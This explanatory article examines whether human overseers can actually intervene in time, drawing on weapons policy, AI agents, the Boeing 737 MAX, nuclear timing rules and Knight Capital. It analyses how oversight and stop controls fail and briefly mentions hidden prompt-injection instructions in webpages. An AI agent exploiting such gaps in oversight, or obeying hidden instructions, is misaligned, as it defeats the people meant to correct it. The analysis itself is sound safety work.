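# Human-in-the-loop oversight and the assumption that a watching human can always intervene

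## The classic oversight models and the assumption they share

In human oversight of an automated system, a person called the overseer watches what the system does and steps in when it is about to cause harm. An intervention is any act by which the overseer stops, changes or reverses what the system would otherwise do. Airlines, power plants and armies have worked this way for decades, and lawmakers now ask for the same in AI. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act, for example, requires effective human oversight of high-risk systems.

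Most human oversight follows one of two models. In the human-in-the-loop model, the system cannot produce its output or act until a human contributes something, usually an approval. For example, a bank officer may have to sign every loan before the money moves. In the human-on-the-loop model, the system acts by default, and a human can prevent, change or override what it does, as when a control-room operator can halt a warehouse full of robots.

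People who watch reliable machines get bored, let their minds wander and come to trust outputs they should check. This is the usual criticism of both models, but there is a separate problem. Even an attentive person who wants to do the job well can fail to prevent harm because events move too fast, the screen does not show what matters, or the stop command does nothing. This problem grows with AI agents, which are systems that receive a goal and pursue it by planning and taking many actions through software tools.

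### Where the models came from

The oldest source of these models is supervisory control, a field of engineering research that developed around aircraft, nuclear and chemical plants, and industrial robots. In these settings, a computer continuously controls the physical process, and a human controls the computer. Sheridan and Hennessy's workshop report, *Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior*, describes supervisory control as a human initiating, monitoring and adjusting processes that otherwise run automatically.

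Thomas Sheridan, the engineer most closely associated with the idea, divided the supervisor's job into five functions, which Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026) list in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*. The supervisor first plans offline what the task is and how the machine should do it. The supervisor then teaches the computer that plan, monitors the machine's actions for deviations and failures, intervenes when something goes wrong, and learns from the episode what to do better next time. At a chemical plant, this might mean choosing a recipe for a batch, entering the temperature limits, watching the gauges, closing a valve by hand when the reactor overheats, and correcting the recipe afterwards.

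Some versions of the list put another function, diagnosing the problem, between monitoring and intervening. This step is easy to overlook, but it matters because an operator can see a needle move without knowing which valve to close. As Baum and colleagues point out, Sheridan built his framework for physical systems with clear ground truth. A reactor has a temperature, and there is a fact about whether it is too high. Overseers of software often lack this advantage. An agent that answers somebody's letters, for example, produces no comparable reading.

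In the same tradition, Sheridan and William Verplank proposed ten levels of automation in 1978, a scale for how much a machine does by itself. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) contains the most cited version. At level 1 the person does everything. Over the next three levels the computer offers a set of options, then narrows the set, then suggests one. At level 5 it "executes that suggestion if the human approves". At level 6 it "allows the human a restricted time to veto before automatic execution". From level 7 upwards the computer acts first, and the levels differ in what it tells the person afterwards, until at level 10 it ignores the person.

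The step from level 5 to level 6 affects the overseer much more than the other eight increments on the scale might suggest. Suppose the computer suggests opening a relief valve, and an alert operator needs another minute to work out whether the suggestion is right. At level 5 the valve stays shut until the operator answers, so the extra thought delays the decision by a minute. At level 6, with a veto window of thirty seconds, the valve opens while the operator is still reading, because the system now treats silence as approval instead of refusal. Overseers at both levels can fail by approving the wrong action, but at level 6 they can also fail by reaching the right answer too late.

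Parasuraman and colleagues added that one system can operate at different levels of automation when gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. This can make human approval a weaker safeguard than it seems, because a person may hold a level-5 veto over the action while the system has already selected, at a much higher level of automation, which facts they see.

Weapons policy is the second root. Most of the public argument about humans "in" and "on" the loop comes from there, and so does most of the confusion about the terms. The governing text in the United States is Directive 3000.09, which the Department of Defense first issued in November 2012, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026). The current public wording comes from the January 2023 reissue, *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023). It distinguishes weapons by who picks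 the target. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. An autonomous weapon, once activated, can select and engage targets with no further human action. "Operator-supervised" weapons are autonomous weapons that an operator can override.

Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* matches these categories to the academic terms. Human-in-the-loop corresponds roughly to the semi-autonomous class, and human-on-the-loop is closest to the operator-supervised class. The match is loose because the same hardware can fall into either class. The defence company Anduril markets its Altius drone as having an operator on the loop, and the drone can fly the whole mission by itself. But according to a 2023 interview with the company's chief executive, the operator must still make the final call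 on each target, which puts the human in the loop.

The Defense Department's policy on autonomous weapons, Directive 3000.09, does not require a human in the loop, though officials often speak as if it did. It requires that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, a think-tank commentary written before the 2023 reissue, pointed out that the phrase "human in the loop" never appears in the policy. Michael Horowitz, the former Pentagon official who had the job of updating the directive, repeated the correction two years after the reissue in *Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Horowitz, 2025). Even so, a Defense Department official told NOTUS, in *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, that under the directive a human operator has "always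 been in the loop" when the military uses autonomous capabilities. That is hard to reconcile with a directive that defines weapons that choose targets without further operator input and sets out a route to approving them.

The directive may soon change. Weaver (2026) reported in *Trump orders military to accelerate use of artificial intelligence* that President Trump ordered the military and the national security agencies in June 2026 to adopt AI faster. The order gave the Pentagon 90 days, until early September, to review and update the directive.

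In machine learning, the third root, "human in the loop" originally described a much less urgent role. Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, give the example of active learning, in which a system repeatedly requests labels from a human annotator for the training examples it is most uncertain about. The annotator is necessary, but their task is to supply information, not to stop anything, and no harm is imminent while they think. Baum and Laux compare the annotator with a manager who could in theory override an algorithm's hiring recommendation. The two roles have almost nothing in common beyond involving a person and a computer, but computer scientists use the same phrase for both.

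### Gates and switches

Kevin Baum and Johann Laux propose describing loops in causal rather than spatial terms. They ask what would happen if the human contributed nothing.

A person is in the loop of a decision process if no run of the process can effectively generate an output without that person's contribution. Baum and Laux call this a gate. A person is on the loop if the process generates an output in every default run, meaning every run in which nobody outside the process interferes, but there is a possible run in which the person intervenes and thereby prevents, modifies or overrides the output or the process itself. This is a switch. On the automation scale, the gate becomes a switch between levels 5 and 6, and Baum and Laux complain that the scale does not mark this change.

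The two definitions differ in logic as well as subject. The gate definition requires that no run produce an output without the human's contribution, while the switch definition requires only that the intervention work in some possible run. The second requirement is so weak that an operator with two hours to react is on the loop, and so is one with two seconds who would succeed once in a thousand tries. Baum and Laux recognize this and offer the definitions as descriptions of a causal position that don't guarantee the human will succeed. They separately define a stronger notion, the human overseer, as someone systematically prepared for the role and in a position to monitor consciously and to intervene, so as to substantially reduce the risks that the AI creates. They don't put a number on "substantially" because there is no ground truth for what counts as safe enough.

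Requiring human approval for every decision does not guarantee oversight either. A person who clicks "approve" without judging the decisions is not overseeing them, even though none can proceed without that click.

When a process requires an overseer's sign-off, the sign-off is a gate, however routine. When it doesn't, an overseer who watches, sees nothing wrong and leaves the system alone has no effect on that particular output. Baum and Laux still think the watching has value, partly because the overseer would have prevented the output had it been defective. This seems right, but it means that part of the value depends on whether the overseer could in fact have stopped the system. When nothing goes wrong, an overseer who could have done so looks exactly like one who could not, because neither intervenes. Years of uneventful supervision are therefore poor evidence that the supervision would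 have worked.

Baum and Laux also sort switches by when the human acts:

| Mode | When the human acts | What the human can change |
|---|---|---|
| Synchronous | While the system runs, before an output takes effect | The decision now under way |
| Asynchronous | Afterwards, in periodic reviews such as daily logs or weekly audits | How the system behaves in future |
| Anticipatory | Before the system acts, by setting limits and permissions that later inspection can revise | Which decisions the system may make at all |

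Oversight is synchronous when a person can act before a decision takes effect, and asynchronous when they can act only afterward. The distinction depends little on how much time passes. If a company holds a day's decisions in a queue until someone has read them, the oversight is still synchronous. An alert that arrives one second after a payment has gone out supports only asynchronous oversight.

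One person can hold several of these positions at once. In Baum and Laux's example, an autonomous car asks its driver to confirm each lane change, so the driver is a gate for lane changes. The car reroutes around traffic unless the driver objects, so the driver is a switch for routing. The car also brakes by itself in an emergency, and they write that the driver is not meaningfully a synchronous overseer of this, because the braking happens too fast for anyone to correct. If the driver can adjust the sensitivity of the brakes beforehand, the driver has only anticipatory control over braking. It therefore makes more sense to ask whether a human is in the loop for a particular decision, and in the seconds around it, than for the car as a whole.

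### The assumption in two texts

The classic models all assume that whenever the system is about to cause harm, an attentive overseer can identify an act that will prevent it and can complete that act in time.

The assumption that a watching human can always intervene is much stronger than the claim that the system has a stop control. It covers every harmful case, whereas Baum and Laux's switch needs only one possible success. It also treats the overseer's attention as sufficient for intervention. Hardly anyone would defend the assumption in this form, but rules and assurances rely on it when they cite an ability to intervene in place of all the conditions that ability depends on.

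The glossary of Directive 3000.09 gives a careful definition with an explicit time limit. An operator-supervised autonomous weapon is one designed to give operators "the ability to intervene and terminate engagements", even if the weapon system fails, "before unacceptable levels of damage occur". Other rules in the directive affect whether operators can use that ability. The interface must be readily understandable to trained operators and give them transparent feedback on the system's status and clear procedures for switching functions on and off. A weapon that cannot complete an engagement within the time and area its commander intended must break off the engagement or obtain further operator input.

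Even so, the definition depends on what the weapon's designers intended to provide. It doesn't specify a number of seconds or a success rate, and two other passages raise problems for it. One is the directive's definition of failure, which covers communications degradation, jamming and enemy cyber-attacks as well as ordinary malfunctions. Since operators must be able to terminate engagements "in the event of a weapon system failure", the designers have to supply a command that still works when an enemy is jamming the link that would carry it. That may be possible for some weapons, but it is a lot for a definition to require.

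The other passage requires three senior officials to approve most autonomous weapons before formal development and again before fielding. The Department of Defense exempts operator-supervised weapons from this review when they defend bases, ships or vehicles with people aboard against "time-critical or saturation attacks" and engage only equipment. In an earlier version of the directive, the department permitted what it called human-supervised weapons for the same kind of attack and barred them from selecting people as targets. The exemption is understandable, since a crew under missile fire cannot approve each shot. But a saturation attack involves more incoming objects than the defenders can handle one by one, so human supervision helps a weapon qualify for lighter review when the operator has the least time to supervise. The ban on targeting people limits the harm a mistake can do but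 does not give the operator more time to catch it.

The second text, OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT agent* (2025), is for consumers. It announced the July 2025 launch of an agent mode for ChatGPT that could browse websites, run code and complete purchases on its own computer. OpenAI told users "you're always in control" and gave two reasons. ChatGPT asks permission before actions of consequence, and the user can interrupt, take over the browser or "stop tasks at any point". OpenAI has since marked the post as outdated, but it remains one of the clearest examples of the assumption.

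In Baum and Laux's terms, OpenAI offered a gate for consequential actions and a switch for everything else. OpenAI explained that it had trained ChatGPT to ask before taking actions with real-world consequences, such as making a purchase. The gate therefore depends on the model under supervision recognising that an action is consequential. If the model misjudges one, the user isn't asked and has to rely on the switch. According to *ChatGPT Agent*, an entry in the AI Agent Index, a catalogue of agents hosted by MIT, the agent can ask the user for feedback but can in some cases proceed automatically if none comes. This is level 6 behaviour, although OpenAI described the product in level 5 terms.

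OpenAI promised that users could stop the agent "at any point", but stopping it may come too late to prevent harm. If a user halts the agent just after it has posted a message, the message is still posted. OpenAI clearly saw part of this problem. It required active supervision, in what it called Watch Mode, for certain critical tasks such as sending emails, and it trained the model to refuse bank transfers and other high-risk tasks. On a help page, it also advised users to stop tasks immediately if something seemed suspicious. That advice only helps when users can see signs of trouble, and the launch post itself warned of malicious instructions hidden in a webpage's invisible elements or metadata, which a user might not see even while watching closely.

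The assurance still has some value because permission requests and a stop button reduce risk, but "always" is too strong. Further down the same page, OpenAI claimed only that these measures reduce risk, and it conceded that the agent's overall risk profile was higher than that of its predecessors.

### What an attentive, willing overseer may still lack

The most useful account of what oversight requires beyond attention is *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024), which draws on computer science, law, philosophy and psychology. It takes the purpose of oversight to be reducing risk, and sets out four conditions a person must meet to do that reliably.

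Causal power is the ability to make a relevant difference to the system or its effects. Someone who can only observe lacks it, as does someone who has only what Sterz and colleagues call pseudo-options, which seem to influence the system but don't. Their examples are a broken stop button and a workplace that disregards the overseer's actions by default.

Epistemic access means knowing enough about the situation to recognise the danger and to know an act that would avert it. The overseer needs to know, though not perfectly, what the system is doing, what the risk is, which interventions exist and what each would lead to.

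Sterz and colleagues define self-control as the ability to decide on a course of action and follow it through. Attention is part of self-control. They imagine a job overseeing a fleet of autonomous vehicles, so uneventful that a normal person cannot help drifting off. An overseer in that job lacks self-control, as does one who is severely sleep-deprived or drunk.

An overseer with fitting intentions wants to reduce the risk while giving due weight to other interests. If a racist supervises a university admissions system and deliberately overrides its high rankings of applicants of colour, the oversight fails even if that person has all the necessary power, knowledge and self-control.

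The ideal overseer in the classic models is awake, focused, conscientious and keen to prevent harm. This person has self-control and fitting intentions but may still lack causal power or epistemic access, because these depend mostly on the machine and the situation. For example, even an attentive overseer cannot stop a machine with a disconnected stop button, or learn a fact from a screen that does not show it.

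Sterz and colleagues allow that self-control may often be a prerequisite for causal power and knowledge, since an overseer who has nodded off will not know what is happening and will not press anything. But they insist that a person can have full self-control without either of the other two. In one of their examples, an overseer sees that a factory robot is milliseconds from severely injuring a worker and slams the stop button by reflex. They discuss whether the reflex counts as a real decision and conclude that it does. The worker's safety also depends on whether the robot can halt within those milliseconds, which is a matter of causal power rather than self-control.

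They also list factors that help or hinder each condition. Exhaustion and automation bias (the habit of letting a machine's answer replace one's own checking) damage epistemic access, self-control and intentions. Time pressure is the only hindrance they list as harming causal power. They also list it as harming epistemic access, but not self-control or intentions. An overseer with a few seconds to react to a warning may not grasp what it means, and one with a split second to override may not be able to press the button at all. Training people to be more vigilant does not address this loss of causal power.

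For Sterz and colleagues, oversight can be more or less effective, and how effective it needs to be depends on the setting. They hold that causal power, epistemic access and self-control are also exactly what moral responsibility requires, so an overseer who never had the power to avert a harm is not morally responsible for failing to avert it.

### Intervention as a chain

The four conditions describe a person in a role, but it also helps to follow a single intervention from start to finish. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026), a framework that grew out of a 2025 seminar on human oversight, ties the capacity to intervene to having both the understanding to recognise that action is necessary and the control to carry it out. Splitting these two requirements further gives five links.

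| Link | What has to happen, once the links above it have held | Condition it mainly tests |
|---|---|---|
| Noticing | The overseer sees a sign that something is wrong | Self-control, and epistemic access, since there must be a sign to see |
| Understanding | The overseer grasps the danger and knows which act would avert it | Epistemic access |
| Acting in time | The overseer gives the command before the chance to give it has passed | Causal power |
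| Taking effect | The command reaches the system and actually stops or changes it | Causal power |
| Harm still avoidable | Stopping the system at that point prevents the harm, which earlier actions have not already caused or set in motion | Causal power |

Write N, U, T, E and A for the five events, in the order of the table. The probability that the overseer prevents the harm is then

P(prevented) = P(N) × P(U | N) × P(T | N, U) × P(E | N, U, T) × P(A | N, U, T, E)

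where the bar means "given that". Each factor is the chance that one link holds when all the earlier ones have held. For this reason the formula does not require the links to be independent of one another.

If each of the five links holds nine times out of ten, the overseer stops a harm with probability 0.9⁵, or about 0.59, and lets through about four harms in ten. These numbers are illustrative, and nobody has measured them for any real system. If the overseer never missed a sign but the other four links stayed the same, the probability would rise to 0.9⁴, or about 0.66. Perfect noticing would stop about a sixth of the harms that previously got through.

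When the links are uneven, the weakest one limits the whole chain, because the product can never exceed its smallest factor. If the overseer acts in time in only one case in ten and the other links stay at 0.9, the chance of preventing the harm is under 0.07. If the overseer also noticed every problem, the chance would rise to just over 0.07, whereas restoring the time link to 0.9 would raise it to 0.59. The weaker a link is, the more improving it can help, so a warning to stay alert does little for an overseer who mainly lacks time to act.

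This arithmetic holds the other links fixed, but in practice they move together. An overseer who pays closer attention may also notice a problem sooner, which leaves more time to think and act, so better attention could raise several factors at once. That benefit depends on there being an early sign to catch, and it disappears when the first visible sign comes late or looks like normal operation. Improving one link can also weaken another. Suppose an overseer studies each alarm for longer, which raises understanding from 0.9 to 0.95 but cuts the chance of acting in time from 0.9 to 0.7. The combined chance of understanding the alarm and acting in time then falls from 0.81 to about 0.67.

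The chain also shows why gates are appealing. When a system actually waits for approval, the overseer has no deadline. A refusal takes effect automatically because the action cannot proceed without approval, and the harm is still avoidable because the action has not happened yet. This removes, or nearly removes, three of the five links. With the same illustrative numbers, the remaining two, noticing and understanding, give 0.81 instead of 0.59.

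The drawback is that the system has to wait every time. Baum and colleagues describe a research-group leader whose AI agent handles dozens of items of her correspondence an hour. It sorts messages, drafts routine replies, schedules meetings and declines requests. If she reviews each action properly, she is back to making every decision herself and has lost the reason for delegating. They argue that the classic models came from systems with identifiable points at which a human could step in, whereas an agent produces a stream of small actions, few of which look important when they happen. She can set limits in advance on what the agent may do, but she depends on a switch for anything she still hopes to catch while it is working, and the switch works only if all five links hold.

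## Time needed to intervene and time available

Two durations decide whether an attentive overseer acts in time. The time required runs from the first visible sign of trouble until the system has actually stopped or changed course. It has five parts:

T(required) = detecting + diagnosing + deciding + acting + the system's own response

Suppose a fallen tree comes into view on the line ahead of a train. The driver has to notice it, work out that it is a tree and that it lies on her track, decide to brake, and pull the lever. Then the train needs time to stop. The time needed to intervene runs from when the tree comes into view until the train stops. The time available starts at the same moment and ends when the system must have stopped to prevent harm, which here is when the train would reach the tree.

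In the chain of intervention, acting in time was one link out of five. But the clock runs through the other links too, so a minute spent puzzling over a display is a minute lost to everything after it. If the overseer would otherwise do everything right, the intervention works with probability

P(T(required) < T(available))

This is a probability because people vary, and so do emergencies. For a worked example, say that the four human parts together take a median of 10 seconds and follow a lognormal distribution, which means that the logarithm of the time follows the usual bell curve. This shape suits human response times because they can't be negative, most of them cluster together, and a few are very long. A parameter called sigma sets the spread. With sigma at 0.6, about two-thirds of responses take between 5.5 and 18 seconds. If the system itself responds instantly, the chance of finishing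 within t seconds is

P(T < t) = Φ(ln(t/10) / 0.6)

where Φ gives the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a value. For a 5-second window, ln(0.5) is −0.69, dividing by 0.6 gives −1.16, and about 12% of the curve lies below that. For 30 seconds the same steps give 1.83 and about 97%.

| Time available | Chance of success, instant stop | Chance of success, system takes 2 seconds to stop |
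|---|---|---|
| 2 seconds | 0.4% | 0% |
| 5 seconds | 12% | 2% |
| 10 seconds | 50% | 35% |
| 30 seconds | 97% | 96% |
| 60 seconds | 99.9% | 99.8% |

A slow stop command hardly changes the chance of intervening in time when the window is 30 seconds, but it removes most of the already small chance in a 5-second window. An overseer whose median response time equals the window fails half the time. With a median of 10 seconds, a 99% chance of success requires a window of about 40 seconds. For a given spread in response times, the chance depends only on the ratio of the window to the median, so an overseer with a median of 10 minutes has the same 97% chance in a 30-minute window as one with a median of 10 seconds has in a 30-second window.

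### Measured times: drivers taking back control

The 10 seconds above are invented, but researchers have measured how long a simpler kind of intervention takes. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) pooled 129 experiments, nearly all in simulators, in which a person had to take over from a car that had been driving itself. Timing ran from the alert or the hazard until the driver braked, steered or pressed a button, so it included the human parts of the time required but not the car's own response.

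The experiments yielded 520 average times, with a mean of 2.72 seconds and a range from 0.69 to 19.79. The slowest came from an experiment that gave drivers a 60-second countdown. Drivers take longer when they have more time available, which the worked example leaves out. When experimenters compared a generous time budget with a tight one, drivers took 1.35 seconds longer on average with the generous one. Drivers with time to spare check their mirrors and adjust their seats before they take the wheel.

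The time people need to intervene therefore depends partly on the time available, and a slow response in a test without time pressure does not prove that people can't respond faster. However, some of the experiments found that drivers under time pressure responded quickly but dangerously, with severe braking or steering. Presumably they saved part of that time by spending less of it on diagnosing the situation and deciding what to do.

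Other conditions changed average takeover times by similar amounts. Holding a phone or other device added 1.33 seconds. Drivers who had already been through one takeover were one second faster the next time, so these averages may underestimate how long drivers need in a real emergency, which is often their first takeover. Estimates of how much an alert helps differ widely. Zhang and colleagues found that alerts saved 0.58 seconds compared with no alert, while *Systematic review and meta-analysis of take-over time from automated driving*, which covers 51 studies, associates alerts with times about 65% shorter.

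These averages don't show how often cars would crash, because the slowest responses cause the collisions. They also leave out drivers who never responded, which makes drivers seem more responsive than they were. For such reasons, Zhang and colleagues declined to say what time budget would be safe. They summarise two earlier reviews that did give figures. One judged anything under 7 seconds insufficient for a fully distracted driver, and the other thought 10 seconds adequate. Those budgets are roughly two and a half to four times the average response time, and the worked example reaches 97% at three times the median.

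### An assumed time: the Boeing 737 MAX

Boeing fitted the 737 MAX with software called MCAS, which moved the stabiliser, a surface on the tail, to push the nose down when the wing appeared to be meeting the air at too steep an angle. A high reading from either of two sensors was enough to trigger it. In October 2018 and March 2019, false readings triggered MCAS shortly after takeoff on a Lion Air flight and an Ethiopian Airlines flight. Both aircraft crashed, killing 346 people.

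The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) then examined how Boeing had assessed this hazard before the aircraft entered service. According to its report, *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), Boeing followed guidance from the US regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), and assumed that pilots would readily recognise unwanted stabiliser movement, take "immediate action" to relieve the extra force on the controls, and follow a memorised procedure if the movement continued. That procedure includes flipping two switches that cut power to the stabiliser's motor. Partly because of these assumptions, Boeing rated the hazard "major", two steps below "catastrophic".

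Boeing tested the assumption with pilots in a simulator, but its engineers produced the stabiliser movement directly instead of simulating the sensor failure that might cause it. The test pilots felt the heavier controls and saw the nose drop, but did not get the stick shaker, a device that rattles the control column to warn of a stall, or the alerts that the airspeed and altitude readings disagreed. The crews on the accident flights faced all of these, caused in each case by a single faulty sensor.

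The Ethiopian flight recorders show that MCAS pushed the nose down for 9 seconds. About 3 seconds after it stopped, the captain began to correct the movement, but only partly. Five seconds after he finished, MCAS pushed again. He countered that fully, the crew talked about the cutout switches, and the data suggest that they used them. The aircraft was still out of balance, and they had to keep pulling on the column. Two brief electrical corrections about 32 seconds before impact suggest that the switches were back on. Five seconds later MCAS moved the stabiliser again and the nose went down. The Lion Air crew countered more than 20 such movements over six minutes before they fell behind.

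These pilots noticed the movement and acted on it within seconds, but with many warnings active, they did not immediately turn to the one procedure that would have ended the problem. According to the NTSB, the combination of alerts did not trigger the pilots to perform that procedure during the first automatic movement. In terms of the time model, Boeing had counted the time needed to detect and act but had allowed almost no time for diagnosis.

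In announcing its recommendations, the NTSB stressed that it had not analysed the pilots' actions, which it left to the accident investigations. A different crew had managed to correct the problem on the Lion Air aircraft's previous flight. They met the same false readings, noticed the automatic movements, used the cutout switches and flew on by hand. The three crews all responded differently, and "immediate" was a poor description of any of their responses. The NTSB asked the FAA to develop proper methods for testing assumptions about pilots, and to make manufacturers consider every alert that could accompany such a failure. In a joint study in 2002, the FAA and industry had pointed out that there was no method for estimating the probability of human error with a particular design.

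### A time set by rule: nuclear plants

Nuclear regulators, by contrast, expect operators to need a long time to intervene, and they require plants to stay safe without operator action during that time.

Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation tells its inspectors in *Early initiation of safety systems* (2024) that safety systems should start automatically for any fault that develops in less than about 30 minutes, and that no human action should be necessary during that time. Where a plant's owner relies on an operator, the owner must show that the operator has enough time to detect and diagnose the fault, then plan and complete the action. Engineers calculate the time available by modelling the fault, and they estimate the time required by analysing the task or watching people perform it.

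Regulators disagree about when the half-hour starts. The association of Western European regulators counts from the event that starts the fault, while ONR counts from when the operator is made aware of it. If a leak goes unnoticed for 10 minutes, operators have 20 minutes left under the European rule and the full 30 under ONR's. Only ONR's rule measures the interval used in the time model. The International Atomic Energy Agency suggests the minimum may be 30 minutes for actions in the control room and 60 for actions elsewhere in the plant.

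The half-hour is a deliberately cautious design assumption. ONR doesn't apply it to estimates of overall risk, which use best-estimate times, or to the handling of severe accidents. It also lets owners of simpler facilities argue for a shorter period. Although pressing the button takes very little of the 30 minutes, ONR holds power reactors to the rule because so many things can go wrong in them that diagnosis may not be straightforward.

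In the United States, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) asks for measurements as well. Under its review plan (NRC, 2016), a plant that wants to rely on a manual action must estimate the time required, compare it with the time available, and justify the margin between them. Different people then check the estimate, using at least two methods if the margin is under 30 minutes. The plant also times its crews in a full simulator. Their average time must not exceed the estimate, and each crew's time plus the margin must fit within the time available, so one slow crew is enough to fail the test. If no manual strategy passes, the NRC says the plant should consider automation.

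Plants have tried to shorten these times. The NRC's *Information Notice No. 97-78* (1997) describes a change at the Salem Unit 2 reactor in New Jersey, where operators had to perform more than 10 manual steps to switch the emergency cooling from one water supply to another. The plant's new procedure assumed that they would have 11.3 minutes after a small pipe break. The NRC found too little evidence that crews could finish in time in the worst case, when a particular valve failed to close by itself. The plant's simulator could not reproduce that failure, and the crew tests had left out the extra steps it would require. Two decades later, Boeing's test also timed people on a simpler emergency than the one they might face.

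The notice also repeats the principle that operator action "cannot be a substitute for automatic safety limit protection". One reason is reliability. For a 1982 cost estimate in the NRC's *Criteria for Safety-Related Operator Actions*, staff assumed that trained operators fail about once in 100 demands in the stressful early period of an emergency and once in 1,000 later on, compared with once in 10,000 for automatic controls. The staff called the uncertainties very large. The NRC closed the question in 2000 without a new requirement because it judged that better training, simulators and emergency procedures had dealt with the concern. There are still timing rules for manual actions. The American Nuclear Society's *Time Response Criteria for Manual Actions at Nuclear Power Plants* (2024) is the current edition of an industry standard for calculating and validating them.

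### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

On 1 August 2012, the staff of Knight Capital, a broker that handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares, had more time to intervene than the nuclear half-hour, but the extra time helped them little. The best account is the settlement order of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator, whose findings Knight neither admitted nor denied.

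The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) traces the failure to a software update. Knight's order router split each customer order into smaller ones and sent those to the market. It ran on eight servers, and a technician forgot to copy the new code to one of them. That server still held an old, disused function, and the update had reused the setting that switched the function on. The function used to stop when the customer's order was filled, but in 2005 engineers moved the counter it relied on and never retested it. So when 212 customer orders reached the eighth server that morning, it kept buying and selling after they were filled.

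Knight made 4 million trades in about 45 minutes, or roughly 1,500 a second. It ended up holding $3.5 billion of shares it did not want and owing $3.15 billion of shares it had sold without owning. Getting out of these positions cost it more than $460 million.

Knight's senior staff were watching and saw a large position building in one account as soon as the market opened. But that account collected trades from several sources, so they could not quickly tell where the trades were coming from. Their monitoring tool raised no alarms, did not display the account's limit, and lagged when trading was heavy. The technology team looked for the cause while the router kept running. In one attempted fix, they removed the new code from the seven servers where it worked. This activated the old function on those servers too, and the losses sped up.

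Knight's staff detected the problem almost immediately and were able to act, but they spent the 45 minutes on diagnosis, and a wrong diagnosis made things worse. They could have disconnected the router before looking for the fault. Knight had no procedure for such an incident, and the SEC concluded that its staff had needed clear guidance on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system from the market. Without that guidance, they had to either find the fault to know what to switch off or decide on their own authority to take a large broker out of the market.

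The definition of time available is also hard to apply to this case, because harm did not become unavoidable at a single moment. When harm accumulates like this, the time available depends on how much loss the overseer is willing to accept. The loss averaged about $10 million per minute of trading, so Knight's staff had about a minute to keep it under that amount. The account had a $2 million position limit, which the router would have exceeded in about a second at the morning's average pace.

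### Automating the first response

A very simple program could have enforced that limit, though no human could have. The classic reply to the problem of time is to let a machine make the first, fast response and leave people the slower decisions about what went wrong and when to start again. Stock exchanges halt trading in a share when its price moves too far too quickly, which gives traders some minutes to find out why. Cars brake by themselves when a collision is imminent. Automatic systems likewise cover the nuclear half-hour, while operators are still finding out what has happened.

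The SEC's market access rule already required brokers to have controls that automatically block orders once a firm exceeds preset limits. Knight paid $12 million to settle the first case brought under the rule (SEC, 2013). One of Knight's trading groups used strategies that shut down automatically when they exceeded their profit-and-loss limits, but the firm had not connected anything similar to the router.

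The reply is a good one, and in all these industries it has spared people from having to act in the seconds when they do worst. But it works only as well as the trigger, and whoever sets the threshold has to guess in advance what trouble will look like. Knight had an automatic check to catch orders priced more than 9.5% away from the market. The check did not apply to orders that came in before the opening, as the 212 orders did, and it would have missed smaller price moves in any case.

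A worse problem arises when the automatic response is itself the fault. MCAS was a fast automatic correction for a real aerodynamic problem, and the emergency the pilots faced was getting it to stop. ONR wants designs in which operators can start a safety system but cannot cancel a "correct" safety action. That protects a reactor from a confused operator, but only if the action is in fact correct. A crew that could not cancel a correction based on a false reading would have no remedy, however much time it had. Automating the first response is safest where stopping is harmless and people can undo it. A broker loses some business when its order router halts, but an aircraft in flight cannot halt safely.

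### How long a window AI agents leave

Baum and Laux suggest that AI agents may act too fast, too opaquely and at too large a scale for any reactive oversight to work, whether live or after the fact. Whether speed is such an obstacle depends on which kind of speed one means.

Unlike an AI agent, Knight's router followed fixed rules, which is how it made 1,500 trades a second. An agent built on a language model is slower between steps because it has to generate text before each one. But ordinary software carries out the agent's commands, often in less than a second. An agent can therefore work for hours and still leave its overseer almost no time to act at the step where intervention is needed. If a command appears on the screen 2 seconds before it takes effect, the overseer in the worked example stops it about once in 250 tries.

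Suppose the research-group leader's agent handles 40 messages an hour, or one every 90 seconds. If each reply stays on her screen for 90 seconds before it goes out, and she is watching, she has nine times the median response time in the worked example and will almost never be too late. If the agent sends each reply as soon as it finishes writing, she has no time. The agent works at the same pace in both cases, so the number of actions it takes per hour is a poor guide to whether anyone could stop one. A designer would need to measure the time between the first visible sign of a bad action and its effect, as car researchers and nuclear plants do for their own operators.

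For a lot of agent work, that gap is long. An agent may write code on a separate copy of a program that nobody will release until the next day, or compare insurance quotes for someone who will choose next week. Mistakes in such work do no harm until a person or another system acts on them. A reviewer who typically needs 10 minutes to find the problem, with the same spread as in the worked example, has a 99.9% chance of finding it within an hour. A human can therefore be fast enough to oversee this work, despite the agent's speed. Nuclear regulators are likewise willing to rely on operators after the first half-hour, though they distrust them before then.

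People can use the time available to intervene only once a sign of trouble is visible and they recognise it. On the morning of Knight Capital's failure, its systems began sending staff automatic emails at 8:01, almost an hour and a half before the market opened. The 97 emails named the router and the disused function, but Knight had not designed them as alerts, and nobody acted on them.

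## Watching without understanding what needs stopping

A person can look straight at a hazard and not realise that they have to deal with it. In *Automation Expectation Mismatch*, Victor, Tivesten and colleagues (2018) had 106 drivers each supervise a self-driving car on a test track for 30 minutes. Then the car in front pulled out of the lane and revealed a stationary car or a garbage bag, which the automation did nothing to avoid. In the two experiments that provided the crash figures, 21 of 76 drivers hit the object while looking at it.

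In *Driver conflict response during supervised automation* (Pipkorn, Victor and colleagues, 2021), drivers received written instructions or classroom training beforehand. These explained that they had to supervise continuously, could steer or brake at any time, and would have to intervene for things such as objects in the lane. If a driver looked away too often or for too long, the dashboard displayed a message to watch the road. The object (car-like objects were balloons) first came into view about 11 seconds ahead, then disappeared behind the lead car and reappeared about 3 seconds ahead.

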